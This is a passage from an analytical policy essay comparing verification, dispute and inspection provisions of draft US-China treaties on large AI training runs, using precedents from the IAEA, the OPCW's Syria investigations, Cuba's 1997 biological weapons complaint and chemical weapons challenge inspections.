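The argument from realism is strong, because neither government seems likely to let its data centres be judged by a council it cannot block. Their precedent for the Council is weaker. They write that the Council emulates the Board of Governors, but that Board has 35 members and decides by majority. The Council is much closer to the START commissions, and it could fail as the last of them did. Wasil and colleagues observe that a bilateral agreement can avoid gridlock but may break down over events outside it, such as the invasion of Ukraine. A crisis over Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could do the same to an agreement between the United States and China.

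Either country can veto a declared training run above 10^22 FLOP, because the run cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Either can also veto a finding that secret training has taken place, so a veto can protect the country under suspicion. The accuser would still have some leverage through its veto over declared runs. China, for example, could withhold approval for American runs until it received a convincing explanation of the alarm at an American site. But this would hold up only the runs that the United States had declared, and a secret run could continue.

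The book treaty sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a more conventional council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it, and ten other members are elected for two-year terms with geographic balance in mind. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. The ten elected members could therefore find the United States or China in breach even if all five permanent members voted against the finding. A conference of all the parties would then consider the compliance matters the council reported.

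The treaty does not specify how many votes a finding needs. Under *Article III*, two-thirds of the council must be present and most decisions require "a majority", but it is unclear whether that means a majority of all members or of those voting. If all fifteen vote, eight votes are enough on either reading. If only ten attend and none abstains, a finding needs six votes if the majority is of those voting and eight if it is of all members. For technical changes, such as a new training limit, members must first spend up to 24 hours seeking consensus. If the same delay applied to findings, the chips in the running example could pass 10^24 FLOP before the vote.

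The two drafts also have different rules for sharing information. The agency in the book treaty keeps the details of a declared training run confidential unless it determines that the run violates the treaty, in which case it must give every party enough information to reach its own conclusion. The MIRI draft guarantees full access only to the United States and China, so other governments would have less basis for checking an accusation or supporting the country that made it.

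The book treaty's council would be the better judge of a dispute between the two powers, since it could at least reach a decision. But a finding against either power would have an effect only if governments were willing to confront a country that makes or controls much of the world's AI. The MIRI design seems easier to negotiate, though it has no formal way to decide the most important disputes.

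### Acting before a finding

Both drafts allow a party with credible evidence of forbidden work towards superintelligence to take Protective Actions, including military strikes, before any council votes. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate with sanctions. The council reviews the action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. They think that openly stating the threat of such action should deter violations and allow the agreement to set limits, such as a ban on annexing territory. They set short deadlines for disputes in the hope that parties will wait for a ruling before they act. In their draft, they also appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action.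 Many governments would dispute this, because Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack.

Under the draft, parties are to try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A training run that could finish in 14 hours is almost always time-sensitive, so the exception could cover most cases in which a state might want to strike a data centre.

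The two-power Council makes this worse. Suppose the alarm comes from an American site and China believes it. The United States can block both a challenge inspection and a finding. China could still impose sanctions, but it would have to persuade other governments without an inspection or a finding to support its claim. The veto makes the agreement acceptable to both powers, but it also removes a step that might have given China an alternative to force. Scher and colleagues could reply that China could use force with or without the clause. That is true, but the clause also obliges other parties to tolerate force that meets the draft's conditions.

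The later review has the same weakness. The Council asks whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and if not, it can respond as it would to any other violation. If China had disabled the American site, China could block a finding against it, and the United States could block a finding that cleared China. The review can therefore reach a result only when the two powers agree, which is most likely when a third country took the action. In the book treaty, a majority of the council could reach a conclusion about any party, and the council would report to the conference of all parties.

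Neither draft explicitly lists weak evidence among the faults the review can find. A council could treat an attack based on a false alarm as unnecessary, but the attacking state would answer that the attack seemed necessary given what it knew at the time. The texts should make the quality of the evidence a separate question.

An attack can also destroy the evidence that the review needs. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions. The Israeli strikes began the day after the Board's finding, although the Board has no power to authorise force. The Straits Times reported that by September 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the IAEA could not establish how much of Iran's enriched uranium had survived. A strike on the 20,000-chip site could destroy the logs and chips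 needed to establish whether the site had been used to train a model. A state that intends to act first should therefore have to deposit its evidence with the technical secretariat beforehand, under seal if necessary, so that the council can review it.

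## Technical secretariats and the independence of investigators

Depositing evidence with a secretariat helps only if governments trust the people who hold it. That trust depends on who employs them, who can dismiss them, and whether they report only what they can show.

### Facts, doubts and legal conclusions

The IAEA's safeguards staff review each state's nuclear programme about once a year. They compare what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news articles, trade data and information that other states volunteer (Krawec, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, 2026). The Director General reports the results to the Board, which decides what they mean for the state's compliance.

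Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors are supposed to report noncompliance, but the secretariat usually avoids declaring it. The Director General did not use the word even after Libya had admitted to a weapons programme. The secretariat is much more willing to say what it does not know, for example that it cannot establish how much of Iran's enriched uranium survived the 2025 strikes. Inspectors can defend such a statement from their own records without accusing anyone. The statement can also be enough for the Board to act under paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement.

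Separating fact from law would be harder for AI, because the limits depend on technical definitions. Suppose inspectors reconstruct a training run at the 20,000-chip site. They count 0.98 × 10^24 FLOP if they leave out computation repeated after crashes, and 1.03 × 10^24 if they include it. If they reported only the higher figure, they would in effect decide the case. They should report both figures and let the board choose the counting rule.

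The Technical Body in the MIRI draft approves training runs above 10^22 FLOP and can authorise exceptions, so it may later have to investigate a run that it approved. Its staff would then have a reason to defend their earlier decision. Separate departments for approvals and investigations would reduce the problem, although both would answer to the same Director-General.

### Naming the attackers in Syria

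Until 2018 the OPCW's own investigators could report that a chemical attack had taken place but not who was responsible, according to TRT World's *Syrian regime air force behind chemical attacks, OPCW team finds*. A joint mission with the United Nations had identified those responsible until Russia vetoed it, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* recounts. In June 2018 the conference of OPCW members voted to give the secretariat the task of naming perpetrators, despite opposition from Russia and Syria. The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work a year later.

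The team applies the "reasonable grounds" standard. In its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team explains that it establishes facts and cannot make final findings of noncompliance or assign criminal responsibility. It sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and its evidence to a UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Whom the team identified |
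|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State (ISIL) |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

IDSA's *OPCW Probe Implicates ISIL in 2015 Chemical Attack on Syria's Marea* describes how the OPCW team linked the mustard agent used in Marea to ISIL's production methods. This finding is some evidence that the team did not set out to blame the Syrian government. It is only a partial test of impartiality, because the governments that supported the team were also ISIL's enemies.

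In these cases, investigators establish the facts and member states apply the law, but the facts leave the states little to decide. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any use of chemical weapons, so once investigators have shown that a state's air force dropped chlorine on a town, the legal conclusion is almost automatic. A report that a data centre ran a certain computation would leave the board much more to decide.

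For Kafr Zeita, the OPCW's attribution team identified the type of helicopter, the airbase and the force that controlled the aircraft, but it could not establish who had ordered the attack. The team's coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, had gone further in 2020, when he inferred from how armies work that attacks like those on Ltamenah could only have followed orders from the higher military command. An AI secretariat might likewise be able to show whose engineers started a forbidden run, but not that a minister approved it. The board might not need that link, because a state can also be responsible for failing to investigate or punish what happens on its territory, as the OPCW team notes about chemical attacks.

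### The Douma dispute

Douma, near Damascus, was the team's most disputed case. Around forty people died there on 7 April 2018, during a government offensive. The United States, Britain and France blamed Syria and struck government targets within days, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) notes that the mission worded its other findings cautiously, saying that the chemical was "likely" chlorine and that it was "possible" the chemical came from two gas cylinders found at the scene.

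Two inspectors objected. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls them Inspector A and Inspector B. In May 2019 a website published Inspector A's engineering assessment, dated two days before the mission's final report. He thought it more probable that the cylinders had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. According to a news report archived by CIMPLE, WikiLeaks published an email that November in which a member of the mission accused the OPCW of altering the original findings to make the evidence of an attack seem more conclusive. In a statement summarised in a United Nations document (2020), one dissenting inspector recalled that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had occurred.

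The critics also complain about missing medical evidence. According to Transcend's *'Highly Protected'*, an article hostile to the OPCW, toxicologists the mission consulted in Germany in June 2018 ruled out chlorine as the cause of death, and the final report's timeline leaves out the trip.

The OPCW responded with an inquiry into the leaks. Its Deputy Director-General told member states in her *Opening Remarks* that she led it with help from two outside professionals (Melono, 2020). The investigators interviewed 29 witnesses, but both inspectors declined to take part. According to Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry*, the inquiry concluded that Inspector A had written a personal document based on incomplete information. It also found that Inspector B had travelled to Damascus but never left the command post, because he had not finished the training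 required for work in Douma, and that he left the OPCW that August, before the mission did most of its work.

These facts weaken the dissent, since someone who missed most of an investigation may also have missed the evidence that answered his doubts. But they cannot show how the cylinders reached the buildings. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) objects that the inquiry dealt with confidentiality and ignored the substance of the inspectors' claims. The objection is fair, and the Director-General made matters worse by appointing his own deputy to examine a dispute about their own organisation.

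The attribution team did address the substance. For its report on Douma (OPCW, 2023), it brought in a toxicologist and two experts on impacts and trajectories, none of whom had worked on the incident before. The team simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, had two outside institutions drop-test cylinders, and used two independently developed models of how the gas spread. It also considered whether armed groups could have staged the scene, for example by placing cylinders over existing holes, pouring bleach or bringing in bodies. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people.

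Nobody can now repeat the measurements on the cylinders. Syria had reported that it was storing them securely, but in July 2021 it told the OPCW that they had been destroyed. It also refused to let the attribution team visit Douma. The team asked Syria and Russia for evidence of staging and received nothing concrete. Russia replied that the 2018 vote had exceeded the members' powers, so the duty to cooperate did not apply. The UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2023) records the debate on the report, in which one Council member refused to question the team's coordinator and France defended the team. An AI agreement would be less exposed to Russia's objection if its original text gave the secretariat the power to name those responsible.

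The critics did not accept the new report either. Transcend objects that the team relied on a different, unnamed toxicologist and that the OPCW has never rebutted the first group's opinion. Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, calls the report another attempt at a cover-up. An earlier paper, *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, questions the organisation's reliance on groups linked to the Syrian opposition and calls for an independent re-examination of all its Syrian investigations. The OPCW did depend on outside groups, and the Syrian Network for Human Rights describes itself as a primary source for all five of the team's reports (SNHR, 2026).

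The evidence for a helicopter attack is much stronger than the evidence for staging. It combines chemical samples that OPCW inspectors collected themselves with impact damage, flight simulations and witness accounts, so one biased source could not have produced all of it. The complaint about how the mission treated the first toxicologists' opinion is still legitimate, because a reader cannot tell whether the mission had a good reason to set it aside.

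More evidence may still emerge. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government cooperated with an investigation by the attribution team, the first time Syria had done so. Syria's state news agency reports that the new government has given the OPCW around 100,000 documents on the old chemical programme (Jeles, 2026, in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW has also verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs found in May 2026. The bombs show that Assad's declarations were incomplete, but they are not evidence of what happened in Douma. The new government has reasons to blame the old one, so investigators will have to test its documents as carefully as anyone else's.

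### Testing intelligence from states

The attribution team cannot compel anyone to give it information, and for most of its existence it could not work inside Syria. It therefore depended on what governments, organisations and witnesses chose to provide. Governments have an incentive to report on rivals and keep quiet about allies, so a lack of intelligence about a state is poor evidence that the state complies.

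The team's fifth report describes several ways to test outside information. Investigators ask for access to the original source as well as the information. If an organisation introduces a witness, they do not pay the organisation and they require it to ensure that nobody has pressured the witness. Specialists check videos and photographs against landmarks and the data stored in the files. Two laboratories analyse physical samples alongside control samples whose contents the OPCW already knows, which also tests the laboratories. Custody records show who held each sample and when.

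Agreement between sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose the probability of forbidden training at the 20,000-chip site is 49%, and a government provides an intelligence report that is five times as likely if the training is happening as if it is not. The probability rises to about 83%. An equally strong report from a second government would raise it to about 96% if it came from a different source, but if both governments had spoken to the same engineer, the probability would stay at about 83%. A secretariat should therefore ask whether two reports share a source, even if neither government will reveal the source.

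The accused state also needs a chance to find such mistakes. The OPCW team normally gives outside information the organisation's highest level of protection and restricts it to people who need to see it. The public version of the Kafr Zeita report omits names, but every party to the Convention, including Syria, can read the missing paragraphs in a confidential annex. An accused state can therefore read the full report but has no automatic right to the files behind it. Restricting access to those files protects witnesses, some of whom faced threats over Douma. It also makes forgeries harder to expose, and the forged documents about Iraq's supposed uranium purchases show that false evidence can be used against a state.

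An AI agreement could let inspectors use secret intelligence to decide where to look, but allow the board to make a finding only on evidence the accused state has had a chance to answer. If a tip about the 20,000-chip site led inspectors to its chip logs, they could report the logs without mentioning the informant. The drawback is that a state could bar the inspectors, leaving the secret tip as the only evidence of training, though the board could still find obstruction.

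The MIRI draft would give the United States and China full access to evidence, which would let each answer an accusation. But this access would also discourage each from giving the Technical Body intelligence about the other, because the accused government would receive it and might identify the source. An engineer who reported a secret run would face the same risk of being identified unless a rule protecting whistleblowers took precedence. Other countries, by contrast, might never see the evidence against them.

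### People who can judge a training run

Most people who have trained a frontier model work or have worked for the developers. They may own shares in a company under inspection, hope to return to it or hold a grudge against it. An inspector who later joins a rival could also take valuable secrets with them. Finding enough specialists is a smaller problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100 specialists would be only 2% of the top companies' technical researchers. However, a secretariat would struggle to match their pay.

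Much of the work doesn't require frontier experience. Someone trained in signal processing can analyse a power record, and an auditor can compare serial numbers with a register. Krawec suggests that data centres could submit confidential inventories of their chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment, which ordinary inspectors could check. A secretariat could also train its own staff, as the IAEA does. It could give them a small cluster on which to build permitted models, but it could not give them practice in frontier training, because the agreement would forbid it.

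The secretariat could hire outside experts for disputes that need such experience. The OPCW team used nine for Kafr Zeita and ten for Douma. An AI secretariat could require its experts to sell their shares and exclude anyone who had recently worked for the accused company or a close competitor. But there are so few frontier developers that a strict exclusion might leave almost nobody qualified. The secretariat could instead appoint experts with opposing ties and have them set out where they disagree.

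As a further safeguard, the secretariat could use control samples to test its experts. It could send two groups the disputed chip logs mixed with logs from known training and known inference, without revealing which were which. A group that classified harmless inference as training, or missed known training, would show bias or incompetence. The controls would have to closely resemble the disputed site's normal work, or the experts could pick them out.

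### Appointment, recall, money and secrecy

Impartial experts need managers who can safely report unwelcome findings. Wasil and colleagues explain that the IAEA's Director General, who oversees the recruitment of inspectors, needs the support of two-thirds of the Board and the approval of the General Conference to be appointed. No single government can therefore choose the Director General.

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can recall the Technical Body's Director-General. If recall needs consensus, like the Council's other proactive decisions, a Director-General who angers only one government is safe from dismissal. But that government could use its veto over the Technical Body to block a shutdown of its own data centres. A Director-General who angers both sides, perhaps by reporting violations by each, could lose the job. Limiting recall to serious misconduct would help, because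 someone who can be dismissed for any reason may write "possible" where the evidence supports "likely".

The veto would also do less damage if it did not cover reports. The United States could then block a shutdown at an American site but could not delay or edit the inspectors' account of what they found there. Sending that account to every party would make it harder for a government to pretend it had acted on the evidence. The two governments would probably resist this, since the draft is designed to give them control.

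States could also put pressure on the secretariat through its budget. If the United States and China paid most of it, either could respond to an unwelcome report by paying late. Fixed contributions and a reserve large enough for a year of inspections would give the secretariat some protection. Voluntary donations make it easy for an accused state to argue that donors influenced the findings. After the Kafr Zeita report, the European Union promised the OPCW continued political and financial support and considered further sanctions, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026). An accused state could cite that promise, although it does not show that the EU influenced the investigation.

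An AI secretariat would need stricter secrecy than the OPCW in some respects, because it would handle developers' code and data. A dissenting inspector would have no safe way to challenge a report under either the book treaty's confidentiality rule for declared training runs or the MIRI draft's provision for sharing evidence between two governments. The agreement could let inspectors attach a signed dissent to any report that goes to the board, with trade secrets removed and the secretariat's reply included. An accused state would certainly quote the dissent, but confidentiality did not prevent this in the Douma case. Syria's supporters quoted the inspectors after leaks, and the OPCW was left defending its confidentiality rules.

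## Consultation and international fact-finding

Investigators like those who worked on Douma usually arrive late in a dispute, after one state has asked another for clarification. Asking is easy, and the accused state can answer without letting anyone into a building or conceding that the suspicion was reasonable. But the value of the answer depends on what information that state chooses to provide.

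### Ten days or five

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* contains a detailed procedure for such requests. A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it directly for clarification, and the other state must reply within ten days. The reply must include enough information to answer the doubt and explain how that information resolves it, so a bare denial is not enough. The first state can also send its request through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward it and another 24 hours to pass back the answer, so this route can take up to twelve days.

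If the answer is inadequate, the state that asked can have the Council seek a better one. The Council may then call for a group of experts, from the secretariat or elsewhere, to examine the available data and write a factual report. If the matter is still unresolved, the state can request a special session of the Council, which may recommend any measure it considers appropriate. A doubt that remains after 60 days, or that seems urgent, can go to a special session of all the members.

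A state under suspicion can also ask the Council to clarify its own situation. This helps a government whose rival spreads rumours without making a formal charge. The Council must inform all members of every request for clarification, so an accuser cannot use the Council in secret.

The MIRI draft borrows from this procedure, allowing 36 hours for an acknowledgement and five days for an answer. Scher and colleagues halved the convention's ten days because digital developments spread quickly, and they concede that even five days may be too long. Unlike the convention, their draft does not require "clarification" to include any supporting information, so a government could arguably comply by sending a single sentence. Restoring the convention's rule on the content of replies would add no delay. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council to deal with a concern that the answer has not resolved.

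Whether a deadline is short enough depends on how many chips are in dispute. The table shows how much of a forbidden run each of three groups of chips could complete before each deadline, at the speed assumed for the running example. The figures are shares or multiples of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for new models.

| Time allowed | 200 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 20,000 H100-equivalents |
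|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours (MIRI draft, acknowledgement) | 3% | 13% | 2.6 times the limit |
| 5 days (MIRI draft, answer) | 9% | 43% | 8.6 times |
| 10 days (Chemical Weapons Convention, answer) | 17% | 86% | 17 times |
| 60 days (Chemical Weapons Convention, referral to all members) | 104% | 5.2 times | 104 times |

Five or even ten days is fast enough for a dispute over 200 missing chips. If the dispute covers the whole site, the chips there would reach the training limit before the government has to confirm that it received the question. There is also less time when chips are used to train existing models further, because the limit is then 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 chips would reach in about 28 hours.

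### What an answer can settle

A clarification can end a dispute if others can check it without trusting the state that gave it. If the operator of the 20,000-chip site blames a faulty sensor, the secretariat can test it. If the register contains a wrong entry, serial numbers and custody records should show the mistake. But if the government replies that its engineers did nothing unusual that week, nobody abroad can confirm it.

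A government's answer may be useful later even if nobody can check it at the time, because it commits the government to one version of events. Suppose the government attributes the alarm to a nightly evaluation of its models. If the chip logs later show no evaluations that week, the false explanation is also evidence against the state, and harder to dismiss than the original alarm. A request should therefore ask for details, such as which programs ran on which chips and at what hours. But a precise question can reveal how the accuser learned of the activity.

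When the suspected run could finish within hours, a request for clarification does little more than alert other governments that something may be wrong and give the operator time to delete records. The MIRI draft does not require the accused state to preserve its logs when it receives a request. An agreement could require the state to do so as part of acknowledging the request, and have the secretariat take a sealed copy the same day. The copy would not stop the run, which would require a temporary shutdown, but it would give investigators something to examine afterwards.

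### Cuba's charge against the United States

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how consultation works without an inspectorate. Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate when problems arise, but it sets out no procedure. Members developed one at review conferences in 1980, 1986 and 1991, according to *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022) by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders. Any member can call a formal meeting by applying to Russia, Britain or the United States, the treaty's three depositaries. The depositaries must hold an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements, and the formal one within 60. Cuba was the first country to use the procedure, in 1997, more than two decades after the convention took effect, as Zanders and Hart note in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*.

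On 21 October 1996 a crop-spraying aircraft belonging to a US anti-narcotics programme flew over Cuba, with permission, on its way from Florida to Colombia via Grand Cayman. On 18 December officials in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that feeds on crops. According to a Cuban account reprinted in The Militant, an American socialist newspaper, the insect had not been present in Cuba before. Cuba concluded that the aircraft had released it, and on 26 December it asked the United States for an explanation.

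The United States replied in February, more than five weeks after the request. The reply came on the 2nd according to The Trench and on the 12th according to the Cuban account. It said that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and had marked his own position with a smoke generator, that the smoke had vanished, and that no fluid had left the aircraft. The State Department later added that on long flights the pesticide tanks held fuel, which left the sprayers unusable. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that by August a US spokesman was making the stronger claim that the aircraft had carried no spraying equipment.

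Cuba answered these points in a technical report, which its ambassador to the UN forwarded in *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba* (Rodríguez Parrilla, 1997). The report argued that international aviation rules do not mention marking a position with smoke. The aircraft was flying under instrument rules, so an air traffic controller was responsible for keeping it away from other traffic. The pilot never told the controller about the airliner or the smoke, and Cuba had recordings of their radio exchanges. Aviation reference works did not list a smoke generator as standard equipment for that type of aircraft.

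The report also disputed the explanation about fuel. The aircraft's main tanks held 228 gallons, enough for about six and a half hours in the air, and the flight to Grand Cayman took about five and a half, so the pilot did not need the pesticide tank for fuel. The flight request had also described the trip as a ferry flight, which means that the aircraft carries no payload.

These arguments cast doubt on the American explanation, but they provide little evidence that the aircraft released insects. A cautious pilot might have wanted more than an hour's reserve over the sea. Even if the tank held no fuel, it could have been empty, as the flight request implied. Cuba's remaining evidence was that the pest appeared about two months after the flight. An American entomologist told the Los Angeles Times that *Thrips palmi* was widespread in the Caribbean and Central America, so it might well have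 reached Cuba without an aircraft. There was also some disagreement over when it arrived. EPPO's *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a bulletin from a regional plant protection organisation, gives March 1997 as the date of the first discovery, but confirms that the outbreak was serious, with an estimated 9,000 hectares of fruit and vegetables infested.

Cuba informed the UN Secretary-General in March and raised its complaint at the UN Disarmament Commission in May, without result. On 30 June it invoked Article V. The formal meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August, 56 days later and ten months after the flight. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) lists about eighty members as participants, with the British ambassador Ian Soutar in the chair. Some governments doubted that the convention covered insects, but they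 agreed to hear the complaint without settling the question. An AI agreement could allow the same, so that a dispute about whether repeated computation counts towards a limit would not delay an inquiry into what the chips did.

The two delegations seem to have had only the first of the three days to argue their cases. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already given an adequate explanation, and the meeting did not pursue the request. According to a news report archived by FAS, an American scientists' organisation, Soutar told reporters that the flight and the infestation were both clear but that the meeting had not established that one caused the other.

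The members disagreed about whether the consultation was complete. Some thought the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult, while others thought matters remained unresolved. They invited governments to send written comments by 27 September and asked Soutar and his six vice-chairmen to try to clarify the outstanding issues by the end of the year. The Trench reports that twelve states responded, but an article by Tamayo gives the number as ten. In Tamayo's account, eight Western states found the charge false or unproven, while China and Vietnam felt unable to draw definite conclusions. On 15 December Soutar wrote to the members that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

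The Trench considers the procedure a success at managing the conflict, since the two governments more or less agreed to disagree and let the matter rest. But it failed to establish the facts, and more debate would hardly have helped. An independent laboratory could have compared the genes of the Cuban insects with those of populations elsewhere in the Caribbean. A match would not have proved the United States innocent, but a strain from somewhere distant would have strengthened Cuba's case considerably. Neither government asked for such a test. Cuba did not demand proof that the aircraft's equipment could not spread insects, and the meeting never used its power to request specialised assistance.

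If the United States and China took a dispute over the 20,000-chip site to a procedure like this, the meeting would probably end the same way. One would present power readings, the other would describe a nightly evaluation, and third countries would have no way to tell which account was right. When Russia called the second such meeting in 2022, over biological laboratories in Ukraine, the convention still had no inspectors to send.

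### An investigation any state can request

Cuba could also have asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate in 1997. The General Assembly created a mechanism for this in 1987. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, any UN member can report a possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The Secretary-General can then send a team to the site and must report the results to all members. The Security Council has no part in the decision, so its permanent members cannot veto an investigation. PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute, notes that the requesting state must offer sufficiently convincing evidence that an attack may have happened.

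The mechanism covers only the use of these weapons, so a government cannot invoke it because it suspects a neighbour of developing or storing a biological weapon. Since 1997 the OPCW has handled allegations of chemical attacks, except those that involve countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Secretary-General's mechanism is still the only international one for investigating alleged biological attacks.

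The Secretary-General's Mechanism has no permanent investigators. Governments nominate people and laboratories to a roster, and the Secretary-General draws on them when a case arises. UNODA's newsletter on the mechanism, *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026), lists 649 qualified experts, who can join a mission, 139 expert consultants, who advise on planning and reporting, and 102 laboratories as of July 2026. The basic training course in Johannesburg that month, the seventh since 2022, had 16 participants. If the others were about the same size, only roughly 110 of the 649 experts have taken it. Participants learn to collect samples, keep custody records, interview witnesses and write up their findings, and they finish by planning a mock investigation. Donations from a few governments, including Canada and Britain, pay for much of the training.

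A roster costs less than a standing inspectorate and can include specialists whom no agency could afford to employ full time, which would suit an AI agreement. But a team assembled after an accusation could not reach the 20,000-chip site before a 14-hour run ended. A roster would be more useful for reconstructing a finished run, or for investigating a country outside the agreement with no resident inspectors.

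Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each block a challenge inspection. The Executive Council can task the Technical Body with compiling documents or hold closed technical sessions, but presumably only if both powers agree. The draft could fill this gap by giving any party the right to have the Director-General open an inquiry, limited at first to records the secretariat already holds. The two powers might tolerate this because neither would have to admit new inspectors, but they would still dislike that a third country could force an official account of what their data centres had been doing.

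### Ghouta

The mechanism's 2013 inquiry in Syria shows how much a team can establish when it reaches the site. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had set up the team in March, five months before rockets hit the Ghouta area outside Damascus on 21 August and reportedly killed hundreds of people. The Swedish scientist Åke Sellström led the team, with help from the OPCW and the World Health Organization.

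UN News' *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria* (2013) reports that the team interviewed more than 50 survivors, medical staff and first responders, collected 30 soil and environmental samples, and took blood, urine and hair from survivors. Tests found the nerve agent sarin in 85% of the blood samples and on most of the rocket fragments. Because the team had deliberately looked for survivors with signs of exposure, the 85% is not an estimate of the share of residents exposed. But the chemical evidence, munitions and testimony all agreed, and in September the team reported "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin.

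The team's final report in December also covered other alleged attacks. It gathered information on four of them and could not corroborate two more, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). These mixed results make the firm conclusion on Ghouta more believable, because a team determined to confirm every allegation would not have reported that it could not corroborate two.

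The team did not identify the attackers, because its mandate was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used and on what scale. Ban said it was for others to decide whether to pursue the question of responsibility. Such a mandate is probably easier for governments to accept, and it lets investigators publish facts before anyone has settled who was to blame. The drawback was that the UN had confirmed a war crime without naming a culprit. OPCW members later gave the organization's secretariat the power to attribute attacks.

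For AI, establishing what happened would often also show who was responsible. If investigators find that a registered site carried out a forbidden run, they already know which government had a duty to prevent it. Rented computing power is a harder case. Scher and colleagues mention a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Investigators might prove that a forbidden run took place long before anyone could show which of the three governments had known about it. A mandate limited to the facts would let them report the run at once, and the board could order the chips switched off while it worked out who was responsible.

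Evidence of a training run would be less durable than the evidence in Ghouta was. Sarin was still detectable in blood and on metal when Sellström's team took its samples, and nobody could have removed it from every survivor. A training run leaves mainly files, such as logs and saved copies of the model, which its operator can erase or move abroad within hours. Investigators who arrived three weeks later would depend on whatever the secretariat had already copied.

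## Challenge inspections and special inspections

A challenge inspection is meant to get inspectors to a suspected site within days of another state's request, even if the accused state objects. The United States proposed such inspections for chemical weapons in 1984, when Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that allowed them at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Until then, governments had checked arms agreements with their own satellites and spies. The Chemical Weapons Convention adopted the idea but added protections for the inspected state. In almost thirty years, no member has requested a challenge inspection.

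### From request to report

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of any place that another member controls, declared or not. Only states have this right, and *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a law journal article, points out that the OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection itself. The requesting state should try to clarify the matter first where possible, but it does not have to. It sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time, with the information that made it suspicious. The Director-General checks the request and passes it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to land.

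The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping the inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats, only 39 members can vote, so the inspection proceeds if nine of them abstain or stay away.

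Once the team has landed, the two sides settle the perimeter, the boundary of the area under inspection. The host can accept the perimeter in the request or propose another. The annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing, even if the two sides still disagree about the perimeter. The host must start watching the exits within 12 hours of landing, and the inspectors join in when they arrive. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, a guide for companies from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the maximum time between landing and the start of the inspection as 27 hours in the quickest case and 108 in the slowest. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

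Inside the perimeter the inspectors have managed access, which means that the host must let them establish the facts that bear on the accusation but may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, log off computers or limit the inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree on another way to show that it complies. For example, it might keep a laboratory locked but let the inspectors test the waste water.

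The accuser may send an observer if the host agrees, and the final report records any refusal. The report also assesses how well the host cooperated, and it goes to every member. The Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay part of the cost.

### Other ways to start an inspection

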